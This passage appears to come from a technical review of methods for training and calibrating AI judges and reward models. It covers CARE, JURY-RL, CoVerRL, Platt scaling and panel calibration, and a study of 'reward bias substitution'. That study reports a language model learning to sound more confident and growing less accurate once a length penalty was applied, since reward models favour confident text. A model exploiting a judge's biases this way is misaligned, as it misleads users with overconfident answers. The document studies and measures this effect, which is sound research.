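|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes and randomly chosen labels | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels barely helped while the wrong votes stayed in the data. Training on the random labels without any votes worked better. Adding unlabeled data can therefore hurt, which a developer with a small labeled set might not expect.

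When a judge has only two possible verdicts, the measure CARE uses to rank errors rates every wrong majority vote as equally harmful. The measure is the distance between the weights that GRPO gives a group of responses under the voted label and under the true one. Suppose a judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, six of them wrong. The voted label gives each wrong verdict a weight of 0.58 and each right one −1.73, and the true label reverses the signs. For eight verdicts, the distance is 5.7 however the votes split.

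The exception is a unanimous wrong vote. All eight weights are then zero under either label, so the distance is zero and the correction has no effect on GRPO training. Ordinary supervised training could still use the correction. Since sharpening makes wrong votes unanimous, labels bought early would be more useful for GRPO than labels bought late.

CARE can also miss some common errors, because its classifiers learn from labels purchased for questions they already rate as unreliable. If they rate a common kind of error as reliable, such as a confident preference for longer answers, CARE may never buy the labels that would reveal it.

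### Checking proofs and reasoning

On some tasks, software can supply the missing evidence. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model vote on the answer to a mathematics problem, then tries to prove the winning answer in Lean, a proof-checking language. If the proof succeeds, the method rewards responses with that answer. Otherwise, it slightly penalizes that answer and favors the more popular of the others.

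The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code, following instructions and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

JURY-RL performed as well as training on the correct answers. A variant that rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, lower than plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variant reinforcing false agreement. But the variant rewards the majority answer in every case, as plain voting does, so differences between runs or an unstated detail of the setup may explain the gap.

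Even this verifier made mistakes. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. It approved 88.0% of all correct answers, while the judge approved 96.1%. The verifier's errors came mainly from the steps around the proof checker, such as translating a problem into Lean. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof doesn't show that the answer to the original problem is correct.

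Penalizing the majority answer when its proof fails also works only if there are many possible answers. With two possible verdicts, penalizing one favors the other. If six of eight verdicts agreed and the proof failed, GRPO's normalization would turn the small penalty into a weight of 1.73 for each of the two dissenting verdicts. A judge would then learn the wrong verdict whenever the majority was right but the software couldn't prove it. Most essays and advice also contain nothing for the software to prove.

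A trained verifier can be used in more cases, but it provides weaker evidence. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to check the reasoning in its solutions. The verifier learns to approve solutions with the most common answer and reject those with the least common one. The method then discards any question on which the verifier rejects at least half of the majority-answer solutions it checks.

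With Qwen3-1.7B, more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct throughout training, whereas under plain majority voting the share fell from about 95% to 80%. Across three models, final accuracy averaged 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with plain voting. The models also became better judges, as their scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench, which they had not trained on, rose from 46.8 to 56.4, from 58.6 to 70.0 and from 49.7 to 60.9.

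The verifier caught only 22% of wrong solutions before training. Afterward, it caught just under half and rejected about 5% of correct ones. It was also easy to break. When Pan and colleagues tried another method that didn't balance approvals and rejections, the verifier learned to reject everything. When they removed its written reasoning, leaving only a verdict, it became less accurate.

The verifier's learned rejections would be less reliable for a judge that chooses between two verdicts. Like majority rewards, they rely on lucky hits, in which the majority answer is wrong but the rejected answer is wrong too. With only two verdicts, if the majority verdict is wrong, the other one is right, and rejecting it is a mistake.

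### Calibrating with a few labels

Calibration uses labels to correct a judge's stated confidence without retraining it. The simplest method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers to the labeled pairs:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·m + b))).

If training has tripled every margin m, setting a to one third restores the original probabilities. The constant b can correct a fixed preference for the first answer. For the judge that was 99% confident but right on 70 of 100 pairs, calibration would lower the confidence to 70% on every pair. Its average loss would drop from 1.39 to 0.61, but it would still choose the worse answer in the same 30 pairs.

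In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) calibrated panels of 38 to 174 judges. The method uses labeled pairs to weight each judge's vote. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote and makes it as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. A second step then uses three fitted numbers to adjust the panel's combined probability.

Li reports large gains from about 30 labels onward. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while a panel of the five most accurate judges needed more than 300.

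These losses are hard to reconcile with the panels' accuracy. Any verdict on the wrong side of 50% has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss of 0.016 that Li reports on JudgeBench means at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. Before calibration, 26% were wrong. Calibration that fits only three numbers could hardly correct so many errors unless the better answer was nearly always in the same position, which calibration could have learned. A developer should randomize which answer counts as first before fitting anything. The general method is sound, but 30 labels may be too few.

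A single calibration curve can also hide a judge's bias. In the earlier confidence-threshold example, an average confidence of 75% would match the judge's overall accuracy but be 40 points too high on pairs where the shorter answer was better. Including the length difference in the calibration could correct this by subtracting part of the judge's preference for long answers. But correcting a bias can have side effects once another model trains against the judge.

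### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call one such side effect "reward bias substitution". They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the highest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
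| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the language model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. A likely explanation is that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confident text higher.

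Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the language model tends to produce. Suppose a judge overrates both length and confident tone, and a developer removes the length bias. If a language model varies its length but hardly ever its tone, the remaining bias would have little effect on training. Another model might vary its tone freely and learn to sound confident. The judge's test scores would be identical in both cases.

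A correction can also look better across all requests than it does among answers to the same request. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all requests, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The second measurement matters more for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same request.

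Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in AI judges, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend that developers use the corrected judge for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different language models. Developers should then compare the resulting answers with those produced using the uncorrected judge, measuring correctness, length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. This comparison can detect new biases only in the features measured.
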